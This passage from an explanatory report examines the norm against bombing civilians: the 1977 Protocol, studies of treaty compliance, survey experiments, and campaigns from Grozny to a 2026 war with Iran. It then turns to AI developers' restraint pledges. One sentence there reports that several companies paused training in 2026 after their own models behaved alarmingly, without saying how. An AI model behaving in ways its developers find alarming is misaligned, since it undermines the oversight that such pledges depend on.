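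The ban on reprisals was the largest change. Unlike the conditional pledges of 1939, Article 51(6) requires a government to spare enemy civilians even while the enemy is bombing its own. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the article would otherwise prohibit. It would do so only after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government, and only to make the enemy stop. Italy and Germany also made declarations that kept some right to respond to serious violations.

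More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, Britain, France and both Koreas. The main countries that have not joined are the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey, most of which have fought wars since 1977. President Ronald Reagan declined to send the treaty to the Senate in 1987, mainly because he thought it would give legal standing to guerrillas and terrorists. The United States still accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. It does not accept that customary law prohibits all reprisals against civilians.

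Nuclear weapons were the other large exception. Britain, France and several other NATO members declared that the Protocol's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would generally violate the laws of war. But the judges could not decide whether it would be illegal in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The case they left undecided is similar to Walzer's supreme emergency, though Walzer required a threat worse than ordinary defeat.

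### Rules and warrants since 1977

The Protocol has no specific ban on using heavy explosives in cities, though an artillery shell or large bomb may harm people hundreds of metres from a lawful target. In November 2022 more than eighty states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to restrict or refrain from using these weapons, "as appropriate", where civilian harm was likely. The declaration isn't legally binding, and Russia, China, India and Israel did not endorse it.

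Governments also made breaking the main rules a crime for which individuals can go to prison. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002, can try people for deliberately attacking civilians or for launching an attack that they know will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The word "clearly" makes the second crime harder to prove than a breach of the Protocol.

Proving in court what an attacker aimed at is hard. In 2011 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina of crimes that included unlawfully shelling towns in 1995. The trial judges had assumed that shells landing more than 200 metres from any military target were not aimed at one. The appeal judges found no evidence for this figure, and acquitted him by three votes to two. The case concerned artillery, but any court that tries to infer a bomber's intentions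 from where the bombs landed will face the same problem.

In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid between October 2022 and March 2023. In March it named Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the men were responsible for attacks on civilian objects. They added that even where a power station might have been a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive.

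Nuremberg's prosecutors avoided charges over bombing. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued warrants for four Russians over attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply, but the problem of unequal treatment remains. The United States and its allies attacked Iraq's electricity supply in 1991, and NATO attacked Serbia's in 1999. Those campaigns differed from Russia's in scale and purpose, but in 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal not to even open an investigation into NATO's. Russia also rejects the ICC's authority, so the warrants mostly restrict where the four men can travel.

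### Do treaties change what armies do?

None of this shows that law saves lives, because governments might sign treaties only when they already intend to obey them, or sign them and then ignore them. Two groups of researchers compared many wars to find out whether law has this effect, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed intentionally in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effect of treaty membership from other factors, and found no evidence that countries bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. The result was the same for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined the treaty, and when the two world wars were left out.

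Military circumstances mattered much more than treaties. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that governments kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. If countries that planned to behave well were also more likely to ratify, the treaties should have looked more effective than they were, so the lack of any visible effect further weakens the case for law.

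Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that treaties matter, mainly by changing how each side responds to the other. His data cover wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to the legal scholar Chilton's review of his later book. Morrow divided each war into pairs of opponents and scored each side's conduct separately on subjects such as poison gas, prisoners, bombing and the treatment of civilians. The scores combined how often and how seriously a side broke the rules, on a four-level scale from full compliance to noncompliance.

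Of the 947 scores Morrow based on direct evidence, 41 percent were full compliance and 6 percent were noncompliance. Opponents tended to behave alike, with scores no more than one level apart in more than 90 percent of comparisons. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, since each side would respond in kind to the other's conduct. Opponents could also behave alike because some wars are more brutal for everyone, so Morrow used a statistical technique designed to separate the enemy's influence from shared causes. He still found reciprocity, and it was between 28 and 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

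### Why the two studies disagree

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a treaty could affect conduct without changing the average. Suppose each side's violations get a score from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst. Without a shared treaty, a country scores 2 against an enemy that obeys the rules and 3 against one that breaks them. With a shared treaty it scores 1 and 4, because it respects a faithful enemy more carefully and punishes a faithless one more harshly. If half of all enemies obey, then the average is

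without a treaty: (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5
with a treaty: (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the treaty did nothing, although it changed conduct in every war.

Morrow's results partly fit this pattern. He found hardly any difference when he compared countries that had ratified with those that had not. The effect appeared once he accounted for the enemy's conduct, and even then joint ratification made full compliance only slightly more likely. The two studies are therefore closer on the average effect of treaties than their conclusions suggest.

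The two studies also measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted dead civilians, while Morrow's main analysis combined eight subjects, including several on which armies behave fairly well. Conduct was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian against orders, but nobody can use gas unless commanders supply it. When soldiers can break a rule on their own, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government ordered the violation, and may retaliate even if it didn't. Bombing had the fourth-best record of the eight. Governments control their bombers fairly closely, but a crew can still get lost, as one did over London in August 1940.

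Neither study properly tests the law on bombing. The Hague and Geneva Conventions said little about bombing, so there was little reason to expect them to prevent it. Morrow scored bombing as a subject on which no state had ratified any treaty, and the 1977 Protocol bound both sides in few, if any, of the wars he studied. A fair test would need many wars between states that have large air forces and have joined the Protocol, and there have been very few.

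### The trouble with reciprocity

Even if Morrow is right, reciprocity protects civilians only while both sides behave. Once one side bombs a city, it encourages the other to bomb one in return, as happened in 1940. Article 51(6) prohibits this response, so governments that follow the Protocol give up the threat that, by Morrow's evidence, does most to enforce the laws of war. Morrow found only seven cases of unilateral restraint, all concerning wounded soldiers, in which a side behaved well despite frequent serious violations by an enemy it could have punished.

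Reciprocity also fails when one side can't retaliate, so restraint has to come from someone other than the enemy. Morrow's model fitted the bombing in the Korean War unusually badly because North Korea had no real means of retaliating for the destruction of its cities. Many later air wars were just as one-sided. The United States stopped bombing Baghdad after the Amiriyah strike, even though it had no reason to fear that Iraq would bomb Washington.

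### How shame becomes a cost

A government's reputation restrains it from bombing civilians only if several conditions hold. Someone has to discover what the bombs hit and convince other people. Those people have to think the bombing was wrong and be able to take away something the government wants. The government also has to expect all this before it chooses the target.

Allies can punish a country for bombing civilians most quickly, because they can deny bases, withhold troops or leave a coalition. General Powell restricted the bombing of Baghdad mainly because he feared losing Arab partners. In wars between states from 1900 to 2003, countries killed fewer civilians when more of their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting them. That is consistent with fear of punishment by others, though countries with such partners may also differ in ways the statistics missed.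 It also suggests that treaties can work by giving outsiders an agreed standard for judging a war they aren't fighting, even if signing one doesn't directly change a state's own conduct.

Courts can embarrass leaders they can't arrest, and governments seem to take that risk seriously. In 2001 John Bolton, who became an under secretary of state that year, argued against joining the International Criminal Court partly because its statute would probably have made the United States guilty of war crimes for bombing Germany and Japan. Although he was objecting to the court, his argument depended on accepting that the wartime raids did not meet the new standard.

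Soldiers can also restrain themselves, because many believe that sparing civilians separates an army from a gang. Training and military justice reinforce this restraint, and commanders have practical reasons to want it. Morrow quotes the American general Ricardo Sanchez, who learned from a former commander that perhaps a tenth of soldiers would behave as criminals without training, discipline and leadership. Another American commander, in the Iraqi city of Baquba, limited even nonlethal force against civilians because he feared that his men would get out of control. This restraint is probably weaker among bomber crews, who rarely see the people they kill and may take professional pride in accuracy, as American airmen did in the 1930s.

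### Voters are an unreliable audience

Morrow found mixed evidence for many political scientists' expectation that democracies would be the most careful because their leaders answer to the public. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than those that had not, while ratification made little difference to other governments' behavior. But democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group. Bombing explains about a third of that result, because democracies conducted most of the century's major air campaigns and had no treaty on the subject to ratify.

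*Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars between 1900 and 2003, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 non-combatants. They killed more in wars of attrition. Democratic leaders answer to their own soldiers' families and not to enemy civilians, so in a long war the same voters who might object to a massacre may also demand a quick end by any means.

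Public opinion in the 1940s gave leaders no reason to hold back. *Moral Character or Character of War?* finds virtually no American public opposition to the bombing of German civilians. After the war, 23 percent of Americans told pollsters that the United States should have quickly used many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. If voters restrain governments now, either their views have changed or something now makes them apply views they already held.

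### What a denial gives away

Governments keep denying that they target civilians even when much of their public might forgive it. These denials are useful evidence of a norm, because a government that lies about a raid may get caught, and it wouldn't take that risk if admitting the truth did it no harm. The form of the denial also shows what the government thinks people will condemn. A government that says it was aiming at a barracks accepts that homes are off limits, which it wouldn't be doing if it said that everyone in the city was an enemy.

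Denial doesn't show that a government is holding back. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq publicly denied using chemical weapons because of the norm against them, but it still used them extensively. Morrow quotes an Iraqi general who swore that he had never seen such weapons, then added that he would not hesitate to use them if he were allowed to and had to finish off the enemy.

Justifications can still have consequences, because critics can compare them with the facts. In 2013 American officials said that all US nuclear war plans "apply the principles of distinction and proportionality". In *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*, Lewis and Sagan argued that the plans would need major changes to make that statement true. They proposed that the United States promise never to use a nuclear weapon on a target that a conventional one would have a reasonable chance of destroying. Their argument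 would have been much harder to make if the officials had said that the law didn't apply to nuclear war.

Checking a claim against the facts requires evidence that armed forces usually control. Inkstick's *Deep Dive Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes how New York Times reporters went through more than 1,300 Pentagon documents and visited dozens of bomb sites for a 2021 investigation of American air strikes. Few newspapers could afford this, and most of the strikes were years old by the time the Times published its results.

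### Would Americans approve?

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether the public would punish a president for bombing a city. They gave a representative sample of Americans a news story about an imaginary war in which the president faces a choice like the one American leaders believed they faced in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either continue towards Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The researchers varied the description of the bombing between groups to see what changed people's views.

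| The attack on the city | Preferred it to the invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% | about 60% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | about 48% | about 60% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% | not compared here |

Preference and approval differ because some people would have chosen the invasion themselves but would still support a president who chose the bomb. A leader worried about voters would look mainly at approval, which barely moved when the death toll rose twentyfold. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking result was the 60 percent approval for an attack that would kill 2 million Iranians to spare 20,000 American soldiers. Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty. When the attack killed more civilians, respondents seemed to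 justify it by treating Iranians as complicit in their government's acts or as deserving retribution. Sagan and Valentino conclude that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is shallow.

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) suspected that the original survey's design had produced some of this support. They repeated one of its key questions but varied how they asked it, with some people answering questions about law and ethics before deciding whether to bomb the city. Carpenter's university, UMass Amherst, reports that these people were much less likely to approve, whether or not they knew the law or agreed with it. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions were also less likely to approve. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that most would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

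The result about question order is more persuasive than the one about legal knowledge. People who know the Geneva Conventions may differ from others in education or military experience, and those differences could explain their answers. Question order was part of the experiment, so the change in answers can be attributed to it. Norms often work through pressure to give the respectable answer, so the result could reflect a norm even if the ethics question only hinted at that answer. For example, someone who supports a bombing until a neighbour mentions the law, and then feels obliged to oppose it, is responding to a norm.

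The prediction about real life is harder to accept. A real president would argue for the attack on television, and the soldiers at risk would have names and families. But no president could promise that bombing a city would end the war, as the story encouraged people to assume. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange, the two pairs of researchers still disagreed about how strong the norm was, though all four wanted to find ways to strengthen it.

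Both results can be true, because many Americans may believe that bombing civilians is wrong but not think about that when a story is about saving their own troops. If so, a government's reputation depends heavily on whether the armed forces or their critics describe the raid first, as the different reactions to Sinuiju and Hanoi suggest.

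## Where has the norm failed?

People can blame a government for killing civilians only if they know roughly how many it has killed, and counts from recent wars vary widely in quality. The UN human rights office includes only deaths it has verified, so its totals are too low. Airwars, a British monitoring group, collects local reports of air strikes and grades the evidence for each. Andresen's *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* uses Airwars' figures for the American-led war against the Islamic State (ISIS). For the 2026 war in Iran, the lowest count of civilian deaths is less than half the highest, according to *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, a comparison by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC.

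| Campaign | Deaths | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grozny, 1994–95 | roughly 25,000 civilians, from bombs, shells and ground fighting | Observers working with Russia's human rights commissioner |
| Eastern Aleppo, one month in autumn 2016 | more than 440 civilians, from air strikes | Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian group |
| Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, 2015–22 | almost 9,000 civilians, from air strikes | Yemen Data Project |
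| American-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | 8,252–13,157 civilians, from air strikes | Airwars, cited by Andresen |
| Ukraine, February 2022 to December 2025 | almost 15,000 civilians, from all weapons | UN human rights office |
| Gaza, October 2023 to December 2025 | more than 70,000 people, including fighters | Gaza's health ministry |
| Iran, 28 February to 8 April 2026 | 1,030–2,362 civilians | Hengaw, a rights group in Norway (lowest), and Iran's health ministry (highest), compared by NIAC |

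### Grozny, Aleppo and Ukraine

In December 1994 Russia began bombing Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, a region that had declared independence. President Boris Yeltsin said on television that he had ordered an end to any bombing that might kill civilians, but the bombing continued. When Russia attacked the city again in 1999, it dropped leaflets warning that anyone still there after 11 December would be considered a terrorist and killed. Tens of thousands of people remained, many of them too old or sick to leave. After protests abroad, Russian officials said they had meant the warning for fighters.

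Russia faced few consequences for this. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, suspended the voting rights of Russia's parliamentary delegates in April 2000 and restored them nine months later. Most governments regarded Chechnya as Russia's internal affair. The 1977 Protocol covers wars between states, and a companion treaty prohibits attacks on civilians in civil wars, but in much less detail.

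Syrian and Russian aircraft bombed the rebel-held east of Aleppo in 2016 and repeatedly hit its hospitals. Both governments said they were fighting terrorists. The UN envoy for Syria estimated that at most 900 fighters from al-Qaeda's former Syrian branch were in eastern Aleppo, among some 275,000 civilians. The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, had already denied that his forces used barrel bombs, which are containers of explosives and scrap metal dropped from helicopters, telling an interviewer that he hadn't heard of the army using barrels, "or maybe, cooking pots". Evangelista counts both the barrel bombs and the indiscriminate Russian bombing as deliberate punishment of civilians. In October 2016 Russia narrowly lost an election for a seat on the UN Human Rights Council. By Christmas the Syrian government controlled all of Aleppo.

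In Ukraine, Russia has attacked apartment blocks, railway stations and, since October 2022, the power supply. Its officials usually say they aim at military and industrial sites, and they blame Ukrainian air defences for damage to homes. But in December 2022 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russia was striking the power system and asked who had started it, pointing to an explosion on the bridge to occupied Crimea. The UN verified 2,514 civilian deaths in 2025, more than in any year since 2022. Russia has faced heavier penalties for this war than for its earlier ones, through sanctions and arrest warrants, but most of the sanctions respond to the invasion itself, and nobody can say how much lighter they would be if Russia had not attacked cities.

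### Mosul, Raqqa, Yemen and Gaza

The governments that bombed Mosul, Raqqa, Yemen and Gaza all said they were following the rules, and their critics mostly dispute how they applied those rules.

In March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in Mosul, aiming at two ISIS snipers. The building collapsed and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. American investigators concluded that explosives stored by ISIS had brought it down. In Raqqa, the group's Syrian stronghold, Airwars documented just under 3,000 civilian deaths in four months of fighting, according to Spreading Justice's *Nearly 1,500 Iranian civilians killed in U.S., Israeli strikes, report says*. ISIS made the danger worse by trapping residents in both cities and shooting those who fled.

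General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition against Islamic State, called its air war the most "precise air campaign in the history of armed conflict". The coalition has acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, roughly a sixth of Airwars' lowest estimate. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition reported. Andresen sees no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful. He suspects that the coalition undercounted deaths because what the law allows would be hard to defend in public. The coalition faced almost no consequences for these deaths, and no ally left because of them.

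In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition bombed a funeral in the capital in October 2016, killing about 140 people, and a school bus in August 2018, killing about 40 children. The coalition blamed the funeral strike on bad information from its Yemeni allies. It called the bus attack a legitimate military action, then admitted mistakes three weeks later. UN investigators found a pattern of strikes on markets, weddings and homes, and doubted that the coalition was choosing its targets properly. The United States withheld some guided bombs after the funeral attack and released them the next year. In 2016 the UN secretary-general removed the coalition from a list of forces that kill children, and admitted doing so because governments had threatened to stop funding UN programmes. The Human Rights Council ended the investigation in 2021.

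The air war in Gaza is the hardest case to judge because Israel and Hamas control so many of the relevant facts. Israel began bombing after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel says that Hamas hides its fighters and tunnels under homes and hospitals, and that the Israeli army warns residents to leave. Gaza's health ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians in its death toll. In August 2025, the *Guardian* and the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. By those figures, about five in six of the dead were civilians. The civilian share would be lower if the database omitted many fighters, and Israel says it has killed more than 20,000 fighters.

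The most serious legal criticism concerns proportionality. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, even when the target was a junior fighter. When the targets were senior commanders, officers sometimes accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill one battalion commander and destroy tunnels beneath the camp. Airwars counted at least 126 dead civilians.

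Israel has faced more serious consequences than the coalition that fought ISIS. The International Criminal Court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and Britain and several other countries restricted some arms exports. But the United States, Israel's main supplier, held back only one shipment of heavy bombs, in May 2024, and released it the following January. The United States also imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

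### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, and its defence minister described the prison as part of the regime's machinery of repression. A prison may well be an instrument of repression, but that doesn't mean it contributes to military action. A UN fact-finding mission counted 80 dead, including a child, and found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object, according to Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*.

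On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. That day, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) calls it the deadliest single American attack on civilians since 1991, the year of the Amiriyah shelter bombing, and gives a higher death toll. Missiles also scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports 22 civilians killed there, while Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports 22 killed and wounded combined.

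The UN mission reported in September that both strikes were indiscriminate and amounted to war crimes. At Minab, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but did not check it properly. The investigators found no sign of military use. They concluded that American forces had acted "recklessly", knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian, but did not accuse them of wanting to hit a school. The norm, as it developed after Korea, depends heavily on intention, so an attacker who doesn't check what is in a building can honestly deny aiming at the children inside. If other bodies adopt the mission's reasoning, that denial will no longer be an adequate defence.

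President Donald Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school in Minab intentionally. By mid-September the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry. After the Amiriyah bombing, the United States stopped bombing Baghdad for five days. Nine days after the Minab attack, 400 strikes in one day killed 262 civilians in Iran, according to Spreading Justice.

Many of the deaths were in Tehran. Amnesty International (2026) investigated strikes on three crowded districts in the first half of March and found that the attackers had used explosives with wide-area effects near security buildings. Police stations may be lawful targets in Iran, because the police belong to the armed forces, but Amnesty calls the harm to civilians "entirely predictable". The United States and Israel announced attacks on the regime's facilities that month, but neither confirmed carrying out these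 strikes.

A ceasefire in April collapsed in July. CIVIC (2026), an organization that works to protect civilians in war, cited reports that the United States then struck bridges, energy sites and a port, and that Iran fired at a power plant and a desalination plant in Kuwait. Iran reported another 18 deaths from American attacks in early September, according to CNA's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). In November an Iranian official said both wars had killed nearly 7,200 people, including 623 children, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, and the total isn't limited to civilians.

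The president's Republican Party lost control of the US Congress in November, but high fuel prices and the war's general unpopularity probably hurt it much more with voters than Minab did.

### The nuclear exception

The states that own nuclear weapons still plan for attacks that would destroy cities, though these weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945. Evangelista describes civilians as the "implied targets" of nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the prospect of mass killing. In mid-1947, when the United States had barely a dozen atomic bombs, its planners had already picked out a hundred "urban industrial concentrations" as targets.

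Governments now describe their nuclear targets more carefully. American officials still deny targeting civilians, as they did to the Catholic bishops in 1983. In 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, threatened any aggressor with unacceptable damage to its political, economic and military centres of power, most of which are in large cities. The main legal objection is that an attacker can't destroy a ministry with a nuclear warhead without also hitting the city around it. A treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

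The exception for nuclear weapons may have been necessary to get any rule at all. Andresen argues that states could have agreed on limits to conventional bombing much earlier than 1977, but the nuclear powers refused any limit that might also cover their nuclear weapons. Once negotiators set the nuclear question aside, they made progress.

### How governments evade the norm

Governments have several ways to bomb civilians without admitting that they have broken the norm, and most of the governments described above have used more than one.

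Denial is the simplest way for a government to avoid blame for bombing civilians. It works best where outsiders can't reach the site, as in eastern Aleppo, and it doesn't have to convince everyone. Yeltsin's announcement about Grozny only had to give other governments a reason to wait. A government can also say nothing, which is often safer than lying because critics have no statement to disprove. If neither of two allied air forces confirms a strike, outsiders can't tell which one to blame.

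Governments can also stretch the definition of a military target. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026), a lawyer's essay on Duke University's Lawfire blog, defends a broad definition. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, an object may qualify as a target if it contributes to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, even if it has no link to any particular operation. A power station could therefore be a target because it supplies businesses that fund Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The essay quotes an estimate that the Guards control about half of the Iranian economy. If that is right, this reasoning would expose much of the country to attack, as MacArthur's order exposed every village in North Korea. Rachel VanLandingham, a former legal adviser to the American command responsible for the Middle East, calls the American interpretation "pretty stretched"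 in Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026).

Proportionality should limit the damage even when a target is lawful, but its effect depends on which deaths a commander has to count. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders count patients who would die "very soon" after a hospital lost power, but not what the manual calls remote harms. A child who dies of dirty water a month after the pumps stop would probably not count. A government can therefore judge an attack on a power station proportionate by ignoring most of the people the attack will kill. The essay's author replies that cutting the power may be safer than bombing missile launchers in a crowded street. That could be true of a single substation and a short blackout, but it is much harder to believe of an entire grid.

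Blaming the enemy for using human shields is often partly justified. ISIS used them in Mosul, and the American command says that Iran launched drones and missiles from crowded parts of Dezful, Isfahan and Shiraz. The command added that places used for military purposes lose their protection. This is true, but the people who live there keep theirs. Under the 1977 Protocol, an attacker must count them as civilians even when the enemy has broken the law by hiding among them. Governments that mention human shields usually leave out this obligation, as if the enemy's crime had removed it.

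Powerful allies protect governments from the consequences of bombing civilians. Russia could veto any Security Council action against itself or Syria, and American support has protected Israel and Saudi Arabia. If Western governments condemn attacks on Ukrainian power stations but excuse similar attacks by their allies, other governments can reasonably conclude that the norm is only a way of criticizing rivals.

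### Is the law itself to blame?

Andresen thinks this attention to evasion misses a deeper problem. In his view, thousands of civilians died in Iraq and Syria mostly because the law allowed it. The drafters of the 1977 Protocol assumed that fighters and civilians would generally be in different places, or at least look different, but this was often untrue in the wars that followed.

The drafters had plenty of warning. Quentin-Baxter, a delegate from New Zealand, told the conference that "the whole system of protection" depended on being able to identify who was a combatant. But the longest argument at the conference was about the status of guerrillas. Most delegates wanted to treat more of them as lawful fighters, with the rights of prisoners of war, hoping they would carry their weapons openly and keep apart from civilians. The rules on bombing passed with relatively little controversy,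 and nobody seriously discussed what an air force should do if the guerrillas kept hiding among civilians.

Air power also pushes weaker forces to hide among civilians. A force with only rifles can't survive in the open against one with bombers, so it moves into towns and wears ordinary clothes. The stronger side then bombs the towns. Andresen points out that delegates complained about advanced weapons and guerrilla tactics in the same speeches, but never noticed that the weapons were driving the tactics.

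Andresen proposes stricter rules. Attackers would have to consider whether the whole area a bomb affects is mainly civilian, not only whether it contains a military target. This resembles the abstention rule in the unratified draft of 1923. When weighing the military advantage, attackers would have to subtract the long-term harm that similar strikes have done to their own cause. They would also have to plan operations from the start to avoid civilian deaths as far as possible. Andresen believes armies would lose little, because studies of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq suggest that heavy bombing strengthened the insurgents it was supposed to defeat.

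That evidence is mainly about insurgencies, and ISIS in Mosul was closer to an army defending a city. If bombing mainly civilian areas had been banned, the attackers would have had to send in more infantry, and would have lost more soldiers and perhaps used more artillery. A ban would also give armed groups another reason to move into apartment blocks, although Andresen could answer that the present rules haven't stopped them from doing so.

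His argument also explains some of the failures much better than others. It explains Mosul, Raqqa and part of what happened in Gaza, but not Minab, where the children would have been saved if the Americans had carried out their existing duty to verify the target. Nor does it explain Grozny or the attacks on Ukraine's cities, where Russia was already breaking the law and would have broken a stricter one too.

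### Is the norm broken or dying?

A norm can survive frequent violation, so counting breaches doesn't show where it has failed. The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann suggest looking at what people argue about. A norm is at risk when they argue over whether anyone should follow it at all. Arguments over whether it covers a particular case may even strengthen it, since both sides accept the norm itself.

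By this standard, the rule against targeting civilians survives, because the United States, Israel and Russia do not claim a right to break it. Trump denied that anyone had meant to hit the school in Minab. Israel says it aims at Hamas, and Russia says it aims at soldiers and arms factories.

Protection for what civilians need to survive looks much weaker. Putin admitted to striking Ukraine's power supply and called it retaliation. In April 2026 Trump threatened every bridge and power plant in Iran and wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Asked about war crimes, he said he was "not at all" concerned, according to KBSI's *Trump statements about Iran raise questions about international law*. PolitiFact reported that he also described attacks on such targets as "retribution" for Americans whom Iran had killed. Both presidents invoked retaliation, an excuse that the Protocol's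 ban on reprisals was meant to remove.

A second sign is how others react, especially the attacker's usual supporters. The Lawfire essay defends attacks on parts of the grid, and even some reprisals, but it calls an attack of the kind Trump threatened "plainly illegal" and argues that the threat hurt the American war effort. More than 100 experts in international law signed a letter of protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Operation Epic Fury Illegal?*. Trump accepted a ceasefire before his deadline ran out, but this can't be credited to his critics, since he had been using the threat to make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

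A norm can also weaken inside the armed forces before governments change what they say. In their letter, the experts warned that the United States was eroding its internal safeguards against unlawful force. In 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force and promised to end "stupid rules of engagement", while the Pentagon moved to close its office for reducing civilian harm. The Minab strike doesn't prove that these changes caused deaths, because careful staffs made similar mistakes in 1991. But without lawyers, training and reviews of past strikes, each new group of officers will know less about the rule.

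The last sign is imitation. One country's breach may do little harm to a norm if others condemn it and behave differently. The Lawfire essay observes that lawyers' objections to "war-supporting" targets have faded since Ukraine, which has good reason to hit back, made attacks on Russia's oil industry central to its strategy. An oil terminal is a better military target than a city's heating plant, but the argument for attacking the terminal makes it easier to defend attacking the plant. Russia, the United States and Iran have all now attacked energy supplies or threatened to destroy them. On this evidence, the restraint on attacking power and water is dying, while the rule against aiming at people is badly broken. That rule would be dying too if a government announced that it had bombed a residential district to frighten the people living there, and its allies kept supplying the bombs without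 objecting.

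## Have AI developers kept their individual promises of restraint?

AI developers only began promising restraint in 2019, mostly as individual companies. They have largely kept the promises that required little of them. Anthropic made the most demanding promise, to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, but dropped it less than two and a half years later without having paused training. In 2026, several companies did hold back models or interrupt training, often because one of their own models had behaved alarmingly.

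### Promises from GPT-2 to Seoul

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text convincingly for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. By August two computer scientists had built and published their own copy of the full-sized model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full-sized model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had kept its word, but nobody could tell whether the delay had prevented harm or the model had never been dangerous.

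Four years later, in July 2023, the White House got seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

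The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. Every company had described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

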